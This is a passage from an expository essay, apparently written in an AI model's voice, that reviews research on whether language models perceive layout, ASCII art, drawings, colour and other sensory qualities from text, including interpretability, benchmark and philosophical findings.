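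If the data is decisive, the models trained on unwrapped text should fail at every size. The researchers could also vary the share of wrapped text. Under Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model trained on half the share of wrapped text should need about twice as many training tokens to learn to wrap. Tables and hashes complicate this prediction because a model might learn to count down by training on them instead, so some of the corpora would have to leave them out too.

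A first step needing less compute would be to train GPT-2-XL briefly on wrapped text. Todd and colleagues needed only 1,600 documents to bring Llama's average error down to 4.6 characters, though Llama could already count. If GPT-2-XL learned nearly as fast, its size and design are unlikely to have limited its line counting.

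## Pictures, tables and layouts made of characters

A character count could also help a model recognise ASCII art, which is pictures made of letters and punctuation. To recognise a picture from its text, a model has to find each character's column, work out which characters on different lines sit above one another, and group them into shapes such as a head or a mouth. Finding the columns is the part most like line wrapping, because a character's column is its distance from the last line break.

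### How tokens break up a face

This face takes four lines:

```
 _____
/ o o \
|  ^  |
\ --- /
```

The model receives one string with three line breaks. If spaces and breaks are counted, the left eye is character 10, the nose is character 19, and the mouth is characters 26 to 28. Moving straight down one line usually means moving 8 places along the string, 7 for the characters in a line and 1 for the break. Moving from the first line to the second takes only 7 places, because the first line has no space at its end. A model that always moved 8 places would therefore misalign the top of the head, and line lengths vary much more than this in most drawings.

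Tokens complicate things further. Tokenizers differ, but one might split the face like this, with brackets around each token:

```
[ _____]
[/][ o][ o][ \]
[|][ ][ ^][ ][ |]
[\][ ---][ /]
```

The third token is the right eye on the second line, the nose on the third and the right side of the jaw on the fourth, so the model can't align the lines by counting tokens. The mouth is a single token that begins with a space, and placing it under both eyes requires information about the token's length and spelling. The two eyes are the same token with the same embedding, so only the text before them distinguishes left from right. Adding a space at the start of every line would leave the picture unchanged for a person but could change the first token of every line.

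Haiku's character count may be too coarse to separate eyes only two columns apart, though it is probably more precise this early in a line. Nobody has tested whether the model uses the count for drawings. It may not need to, because the second line alone looks a lot like part of a face, and a model that had often seen similar strings could recognise it without aligning anything.

### One feature for drawn and written eyes

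Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, searched Anthropic's models for features that respond to parts of drawings. They had Claude generate smiley faces as ASCII art and as SVG, a language that describes a picture as a list of shapes, such as a black circle of radius 5 at a certain point. They removed any comments that identified the picture, then examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer.

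One feature responded to the eyes in both faces and to prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears and whole dogs and cats, in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The eye feature responds to a character or shape when the preceding text makes an eye likely. An "@" on its own did not activate it, but an "@" in the right place did once the model had read the top two lines of a head. In SVG, a circle for the face had to come first. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activity disappeared.

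This is still different from seeing a finished picture. In SVG, the order of the shapes affects the picture only where they overlap, but a model reads them in order and can use only what came earlier. In the code for one person's drawing of a dog, the nose came before the eyes, and no nose feature responded to it. After Tarng and colleagues moved the nose below the eyes in the code, a nose feature responded.

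The features also respond to the wrong parts of drawings. In an SVG of another dog, a feature for mouths and lips responded most strongly to the left jowl. When the researchers moved the curves that formed the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar instead. They compare this to people seeing faces in clouds. Such errors suggest that the model is interpreting the drawing it has been given. It is less clear how much surface details matter, because the write-up describes Haiku's eye feature as sensitive to the colour of circles but later calls Haiku's features resilient to changes of colour.

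The researchers used steering to test whether features can also change what a model draws. Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, while the model writes. They gave Sonnet 4.5, before its training as an assistant, the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without steering, it copied the face with a slightly lower smile. Subtracting a "say smile" feature, which makes the word "smile" more likely, produced a frown, and subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. Steering with the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Adding a "say cat" feature gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

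The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences about smiles and cats, so the steering results are good evidence that the model connects words with ways of drawing. They are weaker evidence that the model recognizes drawings, because features that promote a word in the output worked better for steering than features that respond to a concept in the input. Tarng and colleagues don't report a direct test of recognition, such as deleting the eye feature and checking whether the model can still tell that a drawing is a face.

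Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting, which is fair because the write-up contains examples but no measurements of how often the eye feature detects drawn eyes or responds to something else. The researchers also didn't investigate how the features become active, so it is unknown whether the model aligns the columns of an ASCII face or recognises it from a few familiar strings.

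### Rows and columns in tables

Tables are easier for a model to follow than drawings. In Markdown, each row takes one line, with vertical bars between the cells. The number of bars since the last line break gives the column, however wide the cells are, and the number of line breaks since the start of the table gives the row. A model that tracks both can better predict, for instance, whether the next cell will hold a number or a name.

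Gurnee and colleagues looked for such tracking in Haiku with 20 artificial tables. They found one family of features that responds to separators in particular rows and another that responds to those in particular columns. In larger tables, the probes for row and column numbers had the same rippled geometry as those for character counts, which suggests that the model represents several kinds of position in a similar way. But they describe these results only briefly in an appendix and report no interventions on the features, so the evidence that Haiku uses them is much weaker than the evidence that it uses its character count.

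### Recognising drawings from text and from images

The largest tests of whether models can recognise ASCII art present each drawing as text, as an image or as both. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts. The model picks the right concept from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The wrong options come from the same group as the right one, and human annotators removed any words from the drawings. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also uses four options, with 5,135 drawings in 752 classes (an earlier abstract, *ASCII-Bench*, gave 5,315 drawings). The scores below are averages over concepts or classes, so that common ones don't dominate.

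| Test | Model | From text | From an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCIIEval | GPT-5 | 56% | 88% |
| ASCIIEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 83% |
| ASCIIEval | GPT-4o | 43% | 83% |
| ASCIIEval | DeepSeek-V3 | 36% | text-only model |
| ASCIIEval | Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 40% |
| ASCIIBench | GPT-4o | 80% | 82% |
| ASCIIBench | GPT-5-mini | 62% | 84% |
| ASCIIBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 77% |
| ASCIIBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | not tested |

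Three people who each answered 100 of the ASCIIEval questions averaged 98.3%. When given the drawings as text, GPT-5 scored well above chance but far below the human average. Most of the open models that Jia and colleagues tested scored between 25% and 36%.

GPT-4o scored 43% on ASCIIEval and 80% on the other test when given text, but its scores from images were almost the same on both. The gap in the text scores is hard to explain. ASCIIEval's wrong options may be harder to rule out, but that should have lowered GPT-4o's image score too. Words left in the drawings may also have contributed. Luo and colleagues removed signatures and tags, but any remaining labels would help most in text, where a model can read them directly. A score on a single test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model recognizes shapes in text.

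In ASCIIEval, models did better on small drawings than on large ones when they read them as text, and the reverse when they saw them as images. Jia and colleagues suggest that the most informative characters in a small drawing tend to be close together, so a model can recognise a short string and ignore the columns. They also suspect that tokenization limits performance because it destroys the vertical structure. The effect of size fits the tokenization explanation, but a large drawing also contains more tokens and usually more detail, which could cause trouble even if the model recovered every column.

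When models see an image, they may also read the characters instead of looking at the shape they form. One version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 34.8% on images at the normal resolution and 52.3% when Jia and colleagues shrank them until the characters blurred. Adding the text to the image didn't help GPT-5, which scored 86.4% with both, slightly less than with the image alone.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are more than a year old and probably underestimate the leading models. The score from text rose by 12.5 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and by 17 between Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro. The open models improved much less over the same period.

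### Reading a layout and drawing one

To recognize a cat drawn in characters, a model must both find where the characters are and know what cats look like. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, separated these two problems by using grids containing only letters. Their dataset, Text2Space, pairs each grid of two to eight letters with a description such as "B is to the lower-right of A". They tested whether models could draw a grid from its description, describe a grid in words, and answer questions about where one letter is relative to another.

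| Model | Draw the grid | Describe the grid | Answer from the description | Answer from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1% | 38.4% | 42.0% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.9% | 57.4% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0% | 58.1% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6% | 72.5% | 85.8% | 90.1% |

All the models described grids better than they drew them, perhaps partly because a model writes a grid from the top row down. If the last sentence of a description places F above everything else, F has to go in the first row, so the model must work out the whole arrangement before it starts drawing. When it describes a finished grid, it can deal with one pair of letters at a time.

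However, the scoring probably exaggerates the difference. A model's description of a grid is scored only on the relations it includes, so the model isn't penalized for leaving some out. A grid that the model draws, though, has to match relations that someone else chose.

The questions are a better measure of reading, and the best models answered them almost as well as people. Eleven volunteers in two groups answered ten questions each from grids alone, and the groups averaged 98.6% and 95.0%. From descriptions alone, the volunteers averaged about 87%. The comparison is only approximate because the volunteers answered a small set of difficult questions while the models answered 1,000. Still, GPT-4.1's 90.1% is much closer to the human score than any model's score for recognising ASCII art from text.

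Drawing badly can also hurt a model's answers. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of questions correctly from the description alone, 83.8% when it first drew its own grid, and 92.8% when it was given the correct grid with the description. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B to draw grids. Its drawing score rose from 29.2% to 67.9%, and its accuracy when answering from descriptions rose from 75.0% to 82.2%, although they had not trained it on the questions. Its accuracy when answering from grids fell from 83.2% to 78.6%. So learning to draw layouts seems to have helped the model work with descriptions but not read layouts.

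*Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) compared how well models write drawing code with how well they decide what to draw. Eight open models, trained only on text and code, could use six commands to draw on a 24-by-24 grid of squares. In the translation task, the prompt gives every shape's position, size and colour, for example a red circle centred at row 12, column 12, with a radius of 10 squares. The model only has to turn this into code. In the layout task, the prompt names a subject and the model decides where everything goes.

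The researchers scored translation by dividing the area where the intended and drawn shapes overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. All eight models had a median of 1.0, and their averages ranged from 0.929 to 0.995. The models differed much more on the layout task. One image-reading model used as a judge gave GLM-4 32B an average of 3.57 out of 5 and CodeLlama 34B an average of 1.75. A second judge gave higher scores but ranked the eight models in the same order. Because all eight models scored well on translation, the differences in layout scores can't come mainly from an inability to write the code.

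There is no human baseline for the drawings, and the human data serve only to check the judges. Two people compared 350 pairs of pictures and agreed on 70.6% of them. When the two people agreed and a judge had a preference, the first judge matched them in 61 of 74 cases and the second in 46 of 60. This level of agreement is enough to trust large differences between models but not small ones.

Nedungadi and colleagues also tested whether models keep track of what they have drawn. They took programs that GLM-4 32B and Gemma 2 27B had written, cut each one off after its first shape, and restored the next shape either in its original place or elsewhere. GLM-4 continued drawing 43.8% of the time when the shape was in its original place and 84.6% of the time when it was in an area the original picture had left empty. Gemma's rate rose from 2.5% to 41.2%.

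The only difference was in the digits of the coordinates, so the models were evidently sensitive to where the shape was. The researchers conclude that the models track how complete the picture is. If so, this comes close to implicit perception, since the code gives the coordinates but doesn't state whether the picture is finished. But a model might also carry on simply because the new numbers fit poorly with the rest of the program. (How far such drawings show that a model knows what things look like is a separate question.)

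### Could the models be remembering the drawings?

ASCII art has circulated online for decades, often with a title or under a category heading. Both large benchmarks took drawings from public archives, and ASCIIBench took all of its drawings from one, ascii.co.uk. If a drawing labelled "owl" was in a model's training data, the model could later identify it from stored knowledge, as it would a famous quotation, rather than by perceiving its shape.

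One way to test this is to alter the drawing. *From Building Blocks to Planning* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Bayani, who found that GPT-3.5 was far behind people at handling ASCII art that had been shifted, rotated or made noisy. We would expect this if the model had memorised the originals, but a model recovering the columns from the text would also struggle, because a shift changes the tokens and noise can change them anywhere. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

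Jia and colleagues took 100 drawings that LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an open model that accepts images, had identified correctly from text, and replaced some of the visible characters with spaces. With 20% of the characters replaced, the model still identified 84% of the drawings, compared with 94% for people. This seems to be only weak evidence against exact memorisation, because the model's overall score from text was 28.6%, so many of its 100 correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If it tended to choose certain options whatever the drawing looked like, it would often repeat its guess after the change.

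Results with new material are harder to explain by memory. Tarng and colleagues' features responded to parts of SVG drawings even after the researchers had rearranged the code, and to a hand-drawn dog. A new smiley face may closely resemble thousands of existing ones, but a rearranged drawing of a dog is less likely to match anything in the training data. Memory is an even less likely explanation for Huang and colleagues' results, because a program generated their grids at random and models still read them well. But finding B in a grid with clearly marked cells is more like reading a table than recognising a face, so the grids show that models can recover positions, not that they can combine strokes into an object.

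Familiarity seems to matter for drawing. Nedungadi and colleagues invented their own drawing commands so that models could not reproduce SVG code from memory. When they let the models use SVG, the average layout score rose by 0.37 points out of 5, even after they reduced the SVG pictures to the same coarse resolution. They suspect the score rose because models have read a lot of SVG, though SVG may also be a better language for drawing. Memory probably accounts for part of the scores on artists' drawings too, but nobody has measured how much. Testing models on new, unpublished drawings by artists would give a better estimate.

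### Could the ability come from images?

Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini all accept images. They may have learned what faces look like from photographs and then connected that knowledge to drawings made of text. If so, the ability might still be unplanned, but it would not show that a model can learn to see shapes from text alone. Tarng and colleagues don't address this possibility, and every model they examined accepts images.

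Training open models on images seems to do little to help them recognize drawings made of text characters. LLaVA-v1.5-7B identified 62.2% of the ASCIIEval drawings when they were shown as images but only 24.7% when they were given as text, which is no better than guessing. Its image training had changed the language model itself, so what it learned could in principle have carried over to text. The Qwen family allows a closer comparison. On drawings given as text, the 7-billion-parameter versions scored 25.1% with image training and 27.6% without it, while the 32-billion-parameter versions scored 29.8% with it and 31.7% without it.

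These models all scored close to chance, so they might have been too weak at reading drawings for image training to help. The comparison also can't rule out a benefit in much larger models, or in models that learn from images and text together from the start.

Text-only models can do some of these tasks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on ASCIIEval, which is too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck across more than 3,000 drawings. GPT-OSS-20B, which also takes only text, correctly answered 92.7% of the questions about letter grids. The models that Nedungadi and colleagues tested had no image training, and the best of them produced layouts that the judges rated fairly highly.

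So models don't need images to recover positions or arrange simple shapes, but they may still need them to recognise drawings as well as GPT-5 does. It is also unclear whether the features that respond to both drawn and written eyes can arise without images. Researchers could look for these features in text-only models such as Llama, for which sparse autoencoders are already public. Finding them would show that they can. Failing to find them would be harder to interpret, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored only 27.2% on ASCIIEval and may hardly recognise drawings at all.

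## Knowledge of sight and sound learned from text alone

People who can see and hear wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and what they saw and heard influenced their choice of words. A text-only model can therefore learn sensory facts, such as the colour of lemons, without ever receiving a picture or a recording. This knowledge is harder to distinguish from perception when someone gives the model a caption and asks it to imagine the scene.

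### Colour in word statistics

People call sunsets, flames and autumn leaves sometimes red and sometimes orange, because their colours lie near the border between the two, and seldom blue. A model can learn from this that "red" is closer to "orange" than to "blue", even if no sentence in its training text compares the colours. Colour is a hidden quantity that affects many word choices at once, much like the time of year in Karkada and colleagues' account of the months. Shape and sound also affect word choice. People write that balls, wheels and coins roll, and that thunder, lorries and empty stomachs rumble.

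Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for this structure in BERT and two similar models of the time. They used 18 common English colour terms and a colour space called CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. They placed each term at the average position of the samples given that name in an earlier study, in which 51 people named 330 colour samples.

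This gave them two tables of similarities, one between the words' vectors and one between the colours themselves. They compared the tables using Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons (such as whether red is closer to orange than to green) on which the tables agree, minus the share on which they disagree. With the words in ordinary sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.26, so the tables agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

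The match was modest and mostly coarse. In both tables, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups did not reliably match. Methods simpler than a language model could produce most of this match. FastText, an older set of word vectors, scored 0.23, compared with 0.20 for BERT's average layer. A table of which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17.

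A second test is less impressive than it looks. Abdou and colleagues trained linear maps from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates, and the maps explained 70 to 78 percentage points more variance than with shuffled colours, whether the vectors came from word counts or from the largest models. But the researchers represented each colour sample by the average vector of the names people had given it. Neighbouring samples get similar mixtures of names, so their averages are similar whatever the word vectors are, and random vectors would probably have done well too. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between the samples' names and their colours.

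The differences between colour terms are more telling. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space worse than others, while terms that describe many different kinds of thing matched it better. Terms that occurred more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" did not clearly match better. So the models seem to have learned the structure of colour more from the whole range of a word's uses than from sentences that state what colour something is.

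### Comparing neighbours

CIELAB works for colour, but nobody has a similar map for the appearance of everything. Researchers instead compare a language model with an image encoder, using photographs that have captions. The encoder receives the photographs and the language model receives the captions. For each item, the researchers list its k nearest neighbours according to each model and measure how far the two lists overlap:

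score = (number of items on both lists) / k

Suppose there are 100 photographs and k is 3. For a photograph of a lemon, the encoder's nearest neighbours might be a lime, a grapefruit and a tennis ball. For its caption, the language model's nearest neighbours might be the lime, the grapefruit and a glass of lemonade. Two of the three match, so the lemon scores 2/3. The alignment score is the average over all 100 items, and two unrelated models would get about 0.03. The measure only compares the lists of neighbours, so the two models' vectors don't need to have anything in common, even their length.

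In 2024, Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with image encoders. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world. If that were right, a model could eventually learn from text alone nearly everything another model learns from images.

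Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the agreement depends heavily on the size of the collection. With 1,024 pictures and k = 10, a language model and an image encoder scored 0.135, so they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In the larger collections, pairs of language models and pairs of image encoders still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the best match for a picture of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the image encoder can match it to a car in the same pose while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make.

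When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, the agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Text and images therefore seem to produce similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to around 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the captions explains only part of the mismatch.

Other researchers disagree more about the trend than about this picture. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that newer and more capable language models continue to align better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, while Koepke and colleagues see the trend level off on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, after correcting for the models' width and depth, a measure of overall structure does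 not rise with model size, but the agreement on neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is itself a coarse measure. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger models won't remove it.

### Asking a model to see or hear

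*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* tests whether a prompt can increase a text-only model's alignment with encoders trained on images or sounds. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a caption and asked it to imagine what the scene would look like or sound like. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over that text. Using the neighbour measure described above, they compared these averages with vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and BEATs, an encoder trained only on sounds.

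Asking the model to see made its neighbours more like the image encoder's and less like the sound encoder's, and asking it to hear did the opposite. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see the dish, the model wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

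The two requests had large effects on the model's vectors. The researchers drew an axis from the average "hear" vector to the average "see" vector. For image captions, position along this axis separated the two groups of texts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the 4-billion-parameter version of the model. The AUC measures how far apart the two requests push the model, not how close it comes to seeing. The model's starting score also matters. If Qwen3-32B began near the 0.135 that Koepke and colleagues measured for another model on the same kind of data, doubling its score would still leave about three-quarters of the neighbours unshared.

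Several controls narrow down what causes the shift:

- **No writing.** When the researchers used the vectors from reading the prompt alone, adding a cue lowered the alignment.
- **No sensory words.** Rewriting the model's text to remove sensory language, while keeping the events, reduced the alignment with both encoders.
- **Wrong sensory words.** Adding ten random visual words to each caption also reduced it, so visual vocabulary isn't enough.
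- **Switched sense.** Rewriting a "see" text as a "hear" text moved it towards the sound encoder, and the reverse rewrite moved it towards the image encoder.
- **No instruction.** The form "they imagined seeing" worked much less well than a direct request, so the word "see" doesn't produce the effect by itself.

A simple explanation fits these results. When the model follows the instruction, it writes more about appearance, and its vectors reflect what it has written. The third control shows that the description has to suit the scene, so the instruction changes the topic as well as the style, and the model draws on real knowledge of what such scenes look like. But the controls don't show that the model represents the scene visually, beyond the words. Running the same texts through simple word vectors like fastText would help test this. If the texts' neighbours under fastText moved towards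 the image encoder's by as much, the texts alone would account for the effect.

The model also sometimes misinterprets a caption when asked to imagine the scene. One caption read "MOLA map of Suess". Without a cue, the model correctly explained that MOLA was an instrument that measured heights on Mars. When asked to see the map, it speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption's nearest neighbours no longer included maps of Mars. Alignment rose as the generated text lengthened to 256 tokens, but it could fall by 512 tokens, perhaps because the model had drifted off the subject.

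To test whether the cue helps with a task, the researchers had another model describe the pictures from a visual question-answering test. Qwen3-14B then answered yes-or-no questions from the descriptions alone. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14 on 2,334 questions. The gain is small, and the cue was compared with only one neutral instruction, so another change of wording might have raised the score as much.

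One example from this test casts doubt on claims by models like me that we see, because the cue led the model to recall a fact and made it more willing to guess. The description was of skaters on a frozen river, and the question was whether the artwork was a painting. Without the cue, the model answered no because the description didn't mention a painting. With the cue, it remembered a painting of skaters by the Dutch artist Hendrick Avercamp and correctly answered yes.

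In most of these cases the model takes the subject from the caption and the appearance from memory. The description depends on the present input, since a different caption would change it, but the caption carries little information about the particular photograph. If the shrimp were missing from the photograph, the model could not detect it. Sensory prompting is therefore a way to retrieve sensory knowledge, and weak evidence for perception.

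### Which text teaches a model about vision

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then attached an image encoder to each and briefly trained the combination on pictures. They studied what the text training contributed to each finished model's visual abilities, and call this contribution the "visual prior". Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

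Adding text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, kept improving the results until it made up about 75% of the mixture. A small amount of text describing objects, colours and places also helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. The best of 24 mixtures tested had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, and averaged 32.7% on 16 visual tests.

The results are weak evidence for any exact mixture. A mixture with 70% reasoning text scored 32.6%, and the worst of the 24 scored 30.7%. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of the ranking is probably chance. The benefit of reasoning text is a more trustworthy finding, because it also appeared with two other image encoders.

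It is less clear whether this benefit involves vision. Han and colleagues found it mainly in tests involving science problems, counting or puzzles, and they suggest that models learn general reasoning skills from text and apply them to pictures. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the encoder and on the later training with images. Ordinary web pages were the best source of text for recognition, especially when the object filled less than 60% of the picture. The researchers suggest that varied text names many small things that more specialised text leaves out.

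So a "visual prior" is partly knowledge about the visible world and partly skills that would be useful with any input. Han and colleagues measured it after adding images, so their results show how text prepares a model to learn to see, but not how much the model knew about appearances beforehand.

Drawing is a more direct test, because a text-only model can write code that produces a picture. Han and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Sharma and colleagues had language models draw scenes this way. Vision models trained on the pictures then worked on real photographs. Such drawings are better evidence than a correct answer about lemons, because a program has to specify many shapes and positions that a verbal answer can leave out. But, as with SVG, a model may be reproducing code from memory. The training result also doesn't show that the drawings were accurate, because a vision model can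 learn useful things about edges and textures from pictures that don't resemble anything in particular.

### What text-only models miss

The SensoryVec task in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* tests models on 349 groups of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model gets a group right if its vector for the first word is closer to the synonym than to the opposite, so guessing would give 50%. The task should be easy if text teaches models about the senses as well as experience does.

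| Model | All senses | Vision | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.21% | 70.44% | 74.66% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 71.06% | 75.37% | 65.07% |
| Word2Vec (older word vectors) | 67.64% | 65.00% | 71.33% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.32% | 58.62% | 69.86% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (accepts images) | 63.04% | 58.62% | 69.18% |
| GPT-2 | 50.43% | 47.78% | 54.11% |

Opposites are hard for anything that learns from word statistics, because people use "small" and "big" in nearly the same sentences. The scores show this weakness, but they probably understate what the newer models have learned. Qwen2-7B, for example, would almost certainly answer correctly if asked whether "little" means "small". The researchers took the vectors from each model's last layer. In a model that predicts the next token, that layer mainly represents what is likely to follow, and the same nouns follow "small" and "big".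 BERT learned by filling in missing words from the text on both sides, which may be why it beat much larger models.

The same study's results on perceptual knowledge are harder to explain away. The questions included whether burgundy is more purplish or more orangish than red, and whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models tested, at 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. It is a 2024 model, so today's leading models may well do better. The models had most trouble with vision, especially questions about space, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a rotation. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, scored 38.25% on the visual questions and 71.38% on the others. People often write that coffee is bitter, but they have little reason to write which way the opening of a rotated 7 faces.

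In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared existing human ratings of a much larger vocabulary, about 4,442 words, with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some rating scales had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience a thing through smell or through movements of the torso.

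For each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 did so on all seven scales without a direct link to the senses, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models each did so on two to four of the first seven scales and on none of the sensory or movement scales.

The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. When Xu and colleagues compared the overall pattern of ratings, the two OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but much less well on the movement scales. Google's models matched people much less well on both the sensory and movement scales. Xu and colleagues also found that models with image training came closer to people on scales related to vision, which suggests that models can learn things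 from images that they don't learn from text. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and these comparisons can't fully separate the effect of images from that of a better model.

A poor rating doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, either. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason trained a program to predict people's sensory ratings from word embeddings. They also asked 281 people which of several made-up words evoked a particular sensation. The program's predictions correlated with people's choices for 6 of 11 types of sensory or bodily experience. Nobody had used these words before, so the correlation must have come from their form, which suggests that even a word's spelling carries some information about the senses.

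In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether models can work out what a described picture would look like. Their prompts contained code that draws rectangles and trapeziums one side at a time, with exact coordinates. They shuffled the drawing commands, so the four sides of a shape could be far apart in the code. The model had to count the rectangles and the trapeziums. This is easy when looking at the picture, but with only the code, a model has to find which sides meet and then estimate their angles.

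The study compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with versions their developers had later trained to accept images. The image-trained versions did far better when they saw the picture, but when they received only the code, they did no better than the text-only models, even with worked examples and room to reason. Probes found some information about the shapes in both kinds of model, in roughly equal amounts.

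Text-only models did no worse at this task than models that had seen images, but both kinds did badly. The result also shows the limits of Tarng and colleagues' evidence from drawings, because a random arrangement of trapeziums has none of the familiar patterns found in code that draws a face.

Further training seems to reduce this failure. Singh and colleagues trained a model to reproduce, from the code alone, the internal vectors it would have produced if given the picture. This training never included the counting task or its answers, yet the model became substantially better at counting shapes from code, including in pictures more complex than those it had trained on. The model could evidently form more useful representations of a described scene, but its ordinary training had done too little to encourage them.

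### Does sensing require contact with the world?

Some philosophers would deny that a future text-only model's words were about colours at all, even if it answered every question about colours and sounds as well as a person. On this view, it would have learned only how words relate to other words. The evidence on colour leaves room for this objection because Abdou and colleagues compared patterns of similarity, and such a pattern doesn't fully determine what it is a pattern of. If colours formed a perfectly regular circle, one could rotate it so that "red" stood for green and "green" for red without changing any similarity. Real colour space is irregular, which rules out many such swaps, but something still has to connect the pattern to colours rather than to some other quantity with the same structure.

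Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the possibility of "pure thinkers", beings that think without any senses. He holds that their thoughts could get their content from their inferential connections with other thoughts. A pure thinker could perhaps work out that there is no largest prime number, and its thought would be true. Chalmers attributes to Piantadosi and Hill the view that meaning in language models comes from the role each concept plays, which they offer as an alternative to reference. His own view goes further, because he holds that a pure thinker's thoughts have full truth conditions.

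Chalmers notes that some of his opponents would deny that pure thinkers are possible. Strong externalists hold that what a thought is about depends on the thinker's relations to its surroundings, so a being without such relations would have no thoughts. The example of prime numbers doesn't settle the question for colour, because numbers can't be seen. A pure thinker might know that orange lies between red and yellow and still not know which colours these are.

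Mollo and Millière take the demand for contact seriously, but argue that some language models already meet it. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), which summarises their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider reference the most important. In their view, a model's internal states can refer to things in the world through a causal history. For example, people saw lemons and wrote about them, and those sentences shaped the model. Mollo and Millière give a special role to training on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, but think some models can refer to things in limited domains without it.

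They don't conclude that such models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* questions what the grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference makes it possible for a model to be wrong. If a state in the model refers to lemons, the claim that lemons are blue is a mistake about lemons, not just an unusual sequence of words. Harding's criteria for representation require the possibility of such mistakes but not understanding.

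People blind from birth are the nearest human comparison to text-only models. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which blind people show a striking grasp of which colours are similar. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* cites one in which blind people had much more difficulty than sighted people in sorting animals by colour. So language can evidently convey a lot about colour, but not everything. Blind people can also touch and hear the things that others describe to them, which a text-only model can't do, so their success doesn't show that text is enough.

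Neither philosophical argument implies that a text-only model perceives lemons. Chalmers defends thinking without sensing, and a model that thinks this way still has no senses. The causal history that Mollo and Millière describe connects the model to lemons that people saw in the past, but perceiving a lemon requires information from one that is there now. A caption comes closer, because someone may have written it while looking at the scene. But a person who hears a scene described over the telephone doesn't see it, however accurately they picture it. The length of a line of text is different because it is a property of the text itself, which does reach the model.

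## What models register about authors, tests and their own states

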